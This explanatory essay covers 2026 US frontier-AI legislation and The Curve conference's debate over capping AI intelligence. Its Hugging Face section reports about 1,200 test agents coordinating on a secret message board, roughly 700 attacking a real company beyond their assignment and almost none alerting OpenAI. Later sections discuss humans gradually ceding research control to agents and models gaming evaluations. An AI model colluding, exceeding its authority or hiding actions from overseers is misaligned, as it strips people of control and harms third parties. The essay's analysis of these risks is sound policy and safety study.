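In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety and does not hide his sympathies, describes how the politics had changed by June. The White House had spent months dismissing the risks of such models and trying to override state safety laws. It then ordered a voluntary programme to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, and on 12 June it used export controls to force one of Anthropic's models off the market.

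On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. These terms were close to what people had discussed in Berkeley. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her.

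Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft almost immediately. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he opposed it as written. He liked what federal regulators could add to the state laws. Under Illinois's law, for example, AI companies pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. California's law lets a company meet its requirements with a vague safety plan, as he says Elon Musk's xAI does. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these plans.

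Bullock objected to how much state law the draft would block. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Some commentators thought this meant only the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If that were clearly so, he wrote, most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral. But no existing preemption law uses the phrase, and he expected courts to read it more broadly. So part of the safety camp was willing to make a deal after all, but only to give up state safety rules in exchange for federal ones. Leicht had said from the start that accelerationists would need more than that.

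### What was left by December

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill kept the audits and incident reports, and its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor.

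A month after the midterms, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They were a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws, which was what accelerationists had stood to gain from the bargain.

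This counts against part of Leicht's argument. In October 2025 he had written that neither a warning shot nor a growing movement would be enough to win frontier safety rules. Mythos was a warning shot of sorts, and by December the safety camp had offers that were better than the one he had urged it to take and did not include preemption. Those who had preferred to wait seem to have judged the politics better than he did. He may still be right about what passes, because he warned that safety clauses are dropped in the final negotiations, and these bills have not reached that stage. In early 2026 he forecast deadlock followed by a brief opening after the midterms, and that forecast has held up well so far.

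There was no détente that year, but it makes little sense to blame The Curve for the fight, just as it would have made little sense to credit it with a truce. The super-PAC money was in place before the conference, the Senate's rules gave Democrats a reason to hold out, and a new AI model did more to change the White House's position than any conversation in Berkeley is known to have done. More plausibly, the conference kept some people talking. The Golden Gate Institute for AI announced Krishnan, who had left the White House by then, as a speaker for October 2026, and its conference site also listed Leicht.

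## The 2026 conference and the calls to limit AI

The third Curve took place at Lighthaven on 2–4 October 2026, by invitation only. Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200, depending on how early a guest applied, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI offered discounts to people who could not afford one. The speakers it announced included two members of Congress, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and the president of SEIU, a large service workers' union. They also included Alex Bores and Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which had helped fund the super-PAC attacks on Bores.

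Casey Newton and Eli Pariser both wrote about the weekend within ten days. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) wrote that the questions felt notably more urgent than in earlier years. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) described a chatty, warm event with free snacks and Soylent in the kitchen, but just underneath he sensed "a strong, dark current of fear and dread bordering on panic". Both men had some connection to the institute, which listed Newton as a speaker and published Pariser's essay in its newsletter, though the essay is hardly promotional. In his introduction to it, Steve Newman wrote that he had come away sobered by how much work remained, but heartened that so many people were ready to do it.

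### The Hugging Face incident

Both writers traced much of the alarm to an event in July. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a very hard hacking test that each was supposed to attempt alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents often recognised that hacking a real company was outside their assignment, but investigators found none that had alerted OpenAI.

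Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings in late August. The outside team had two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on the case and wrote 91 pages, but covered only a small part of the episode. They had so much data that they relied on AI agents to read it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. Platformer pointed out that no rule had required OpenAI to make so much public.

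The incident is relevant to the debate between Timothy Lee and Buck Shlegeris at the 2025 conference, where Lee argued that other AI systems would be watching a dangerous one and would try to stop it. During the attack, one agent did veto another's plan to email a real person, and the second agent obeyed. But only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI about the attack. The comparison with Lee's argument is imperfect because nobody had assigned these agents to guard anything and they were all trying to beat the same test. Still, the incident suggests that AI systems will not reliably report one another unless someone has built them to.

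At the conference, the head of one AI lab said the incident had made him much more concerned that the labs would lose control of their systems. Pariser also thought the news had reached people far from Lighthaven. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a report from late October, supports him on this. It put the attack first among the events that had brought fears of losing control of AI into the national conversation. But the report covered a picnic in San Francisco where start-up staff, activists and employees of large technology companies discussed how to prevent a catastrophe, so the people in it were still mostly insiders.

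### What a limit could mean

Newton heard multiple speakers say that we may want to limit how intelligent future AI systems can become. If the labs took this far enough, it would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. He called the idea of a limit the most striking one he heard all weekend, and he thought it was newsworthy that the speakers seemed to agree on it.

The speakers gave few details, so Newton looked for clues in what AI executives had said elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also has a policy of restricting the training and release of more powerful models as they develop new capabilities, and most of its leading rivals have copied it in some form. Other possibilities were to restrict the use of frontier models in AI research, to limit how much computing power a system gets or how many copies of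 itself it can run, and to stop labs from releasing models above a certain level of capability. Newton thought this last limit was arguably in force already.

These measures would have different effects. A speed limit would delay superhuman AI without ruling it out. A ban on release would still let a lab use its best model internally, where self-improvement would happen. Capping intelligence in the sense of Newton's headline would require stopping labs from training models beyond some level. A limit on copies would do little to limit how intelligent any one model is, but it comes closest to addressing what went wrong in July, when hundreds of agents worked together.

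Any cap would also need a way to measure intelligence. Judging by a talk by Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, the line would be hard to draw. She tried to define a "minimum viable superintelligence", a system that could handle text, images, sound and other input, work on its own for long periods, and keep learning as it went. It might still be bad at braiding a child's hair or learning a partner dance, but Toner doubted this would matter much. It would be far better than every human at many things and faster at almost all of them, and it could hand work to many copies of itself. She did not think building one required any extraordinary breakthrough.

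If Toner is right, a regulator could not wait for AI to surpass people at everything, because a system could be enormously powerful well before then. The regulator would have to decide which abilities count and how much of each is too much, then test for them. Speakers on one panel expected models to recognise the tests and increasingly game them.

Newton's own objection was that nobody yet has the power to enforce a cap. No lab could impose one on the others, no country could do it alone, and the current US government opposes the idea. He mentioned two easier steps. Labs could let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic had agreed to do and OpenAI had said it would do too, and the government could waive antitrust law so that labs could cooperate on safety. A few days before the conference, AI leaders had also signed a "morally binding" safety accord with President Trump. Newton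 got the impression that the speakers thought none of this was enough.

At the top of the column, Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. This matters because he takes his two main examples of existing or proposed limits from Anthropic, and rules modelled on its policies would probably suit the company better than its competitors. He does not claim that a cap would work, and he says its importance depends on whether superintelligence is possible with current methods. But someone with no tie to Anthropic might have spent more time on the case against a limit. In 2024 Newton complained that he could not find the accelerationists. This time he reported no guest arguing against a limit, though the institute had announced Perault and Sriram Krishnan, who could have done so.

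### How soon people expected it

Guests at the conference a year earlier had discussed many of the same questions, such as whether people can stay in control of AI and whether it will do more good than harm. It seemed to Pariser that nobody had made a major breakthrough on any of them, and guests now had new worries about agent swarms, cybersecurity and companies run by rogue AIs. The technology also seemed to be advancing very quickly. One lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, when a strange illness was spreading elsewhere and hardly anyone knew what to make of it.

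A panel on how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code at a lab, while people still design the experiments. By the middle of the year, agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. Human reviewers gradually stop saying no, and nobody ever decides to hand over control.

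Pariser wrote that most people he spoke to seemed to believe this timetable. They thought the cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. Another panel's premise was that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027.

Toner expected superintelligence "soon", by which she meant perhaps five to ten years. She said that long timelines "aren't what they used to be", and many guests expected it earlier.

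A year earlier, in his first essay for Second Thoughts, Pariser had reported that Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether self-improvement was near. In 2026 he heard a panel that assumed it would begin within months and asked how to stop it. The difference may be partly due to whom he met. He warns that he saw only a small part of the event and that his interests shaped what he noticed. The institute's advance list of speakers, which it said was incomplete, included neither Kapoor nor Gary Marcus, and a few hours with either might have made his essay calmer.

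Later evidence gives the panel's scenario some support. In early November, Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted in *AI #193* a warning in the document Anthropic had filed with US regulators to sell shares to the public. The company said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. So at least one frontier lab expected something like the first stages of the scenario. It is still uncertain whether agents will be setting the research agenda by December 2027.

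The most worrying remark in Pariser's essay comes from a friend who works at a major lab. The friend had just heard a rival's plan for keeping its AI safe and under control, and was disappointed that it was basically the same as his own lab's. He said everyone had a plan for the next 14 months and nobody had a reasonable one after that. Fourteen months from October 2026 is December 2027, when agents take over the research agenda in the panel's scenario. The friend was generalising from two labs to all of them, and Pariser had no way to check. But the claim is specific enough that any lab could refute it by publishing a longer plan.

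### Speakers without names

Pariser does not name the friend or the employee who brought up the pandemic, and Newton does not name any of the speakers who wanted a limit. Much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule. The rule probably made people more candid, since few lab employees would say on the record that their employer has no plan beyond next year.

Readers cannot tell how much weight to give the claims. "Multiple speakers" could mean three people or a dozen, and Newton does not say how many sessions he attended or how many other speakers discussed the same subject without calling for a limit. Agreement among several people on stage is also weak evidence of what the few hundred guests thought.

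The speakers' identities matter even more than their number. Campaigners had published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence a year earlier, so the demand would not be new if it came from people like them. It would be major news if it came from people who run frontier labs, because they would be proposing to restrict their own product. Readers would then want to know what those labs stood to gain. A cap could protect a leading company by stopping its rivals from overtaking it, and Newton acknowledges a similar fear that the antitrust waiver would let the biggest companies consolidate their power. If the speakers included lab executives, their anonymity prevents anyone from asking them why their labs are still training larger models.

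Pariser identifies speakers a little more fully, usually by mentioning what kind of job they have. These descriptions show that some of the dread came from people inside the labs. He also offered to add the name of anyone who wanted credit.

Toner, who spoke under her own name, gave a longer timeline than the unnamed people around her. The others may have been saying what they believed, or people may make bolder forecasts when nobody can remind them of those forecasts later. But Newton notes that lab leaders were also warning of a possible catastrophe as soon as 2027, so anonymity does not explain the alarm itself.

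### From Berkeley to Congress

Newton suspected that the talk of limits at The Curve previewed a more public discussion, much of which had already begun. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly in mid-September, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. After the 2025 conference, Jack Clark had suggested that the hard right might form a coalition with Bay Area safety researchers, but at the assembly Bannon, one of the hard right's best-known figures, made the same demand as Sanders, a left-wing senator.

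Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, went further with a planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties. Stan (2026) described the plan in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* three days before the conference opened. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) called the ban temporary. Khanna then spoke at The Curve, in a session that Pariser missed.

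More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had also signed a letter with a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The request fits Newton's point that nobody yet has the means to slow down. The letter is better evidence of opinion in the labs than anything from the anonymous sessions, because it shows how many people agreed and exactly what they agreed to.

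By December the idea of a limit had appeared in draft legislation. The SAFE AI Act, one of three proposals that Transformer described that month, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This is closer to Amodei's speed limit than to a cap on intelligence, but Amodei had made his proposal publicly, so the drafters could have heard about it outside Berkeley. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until the middle of 2028, about six months after the panel's scenario ends.
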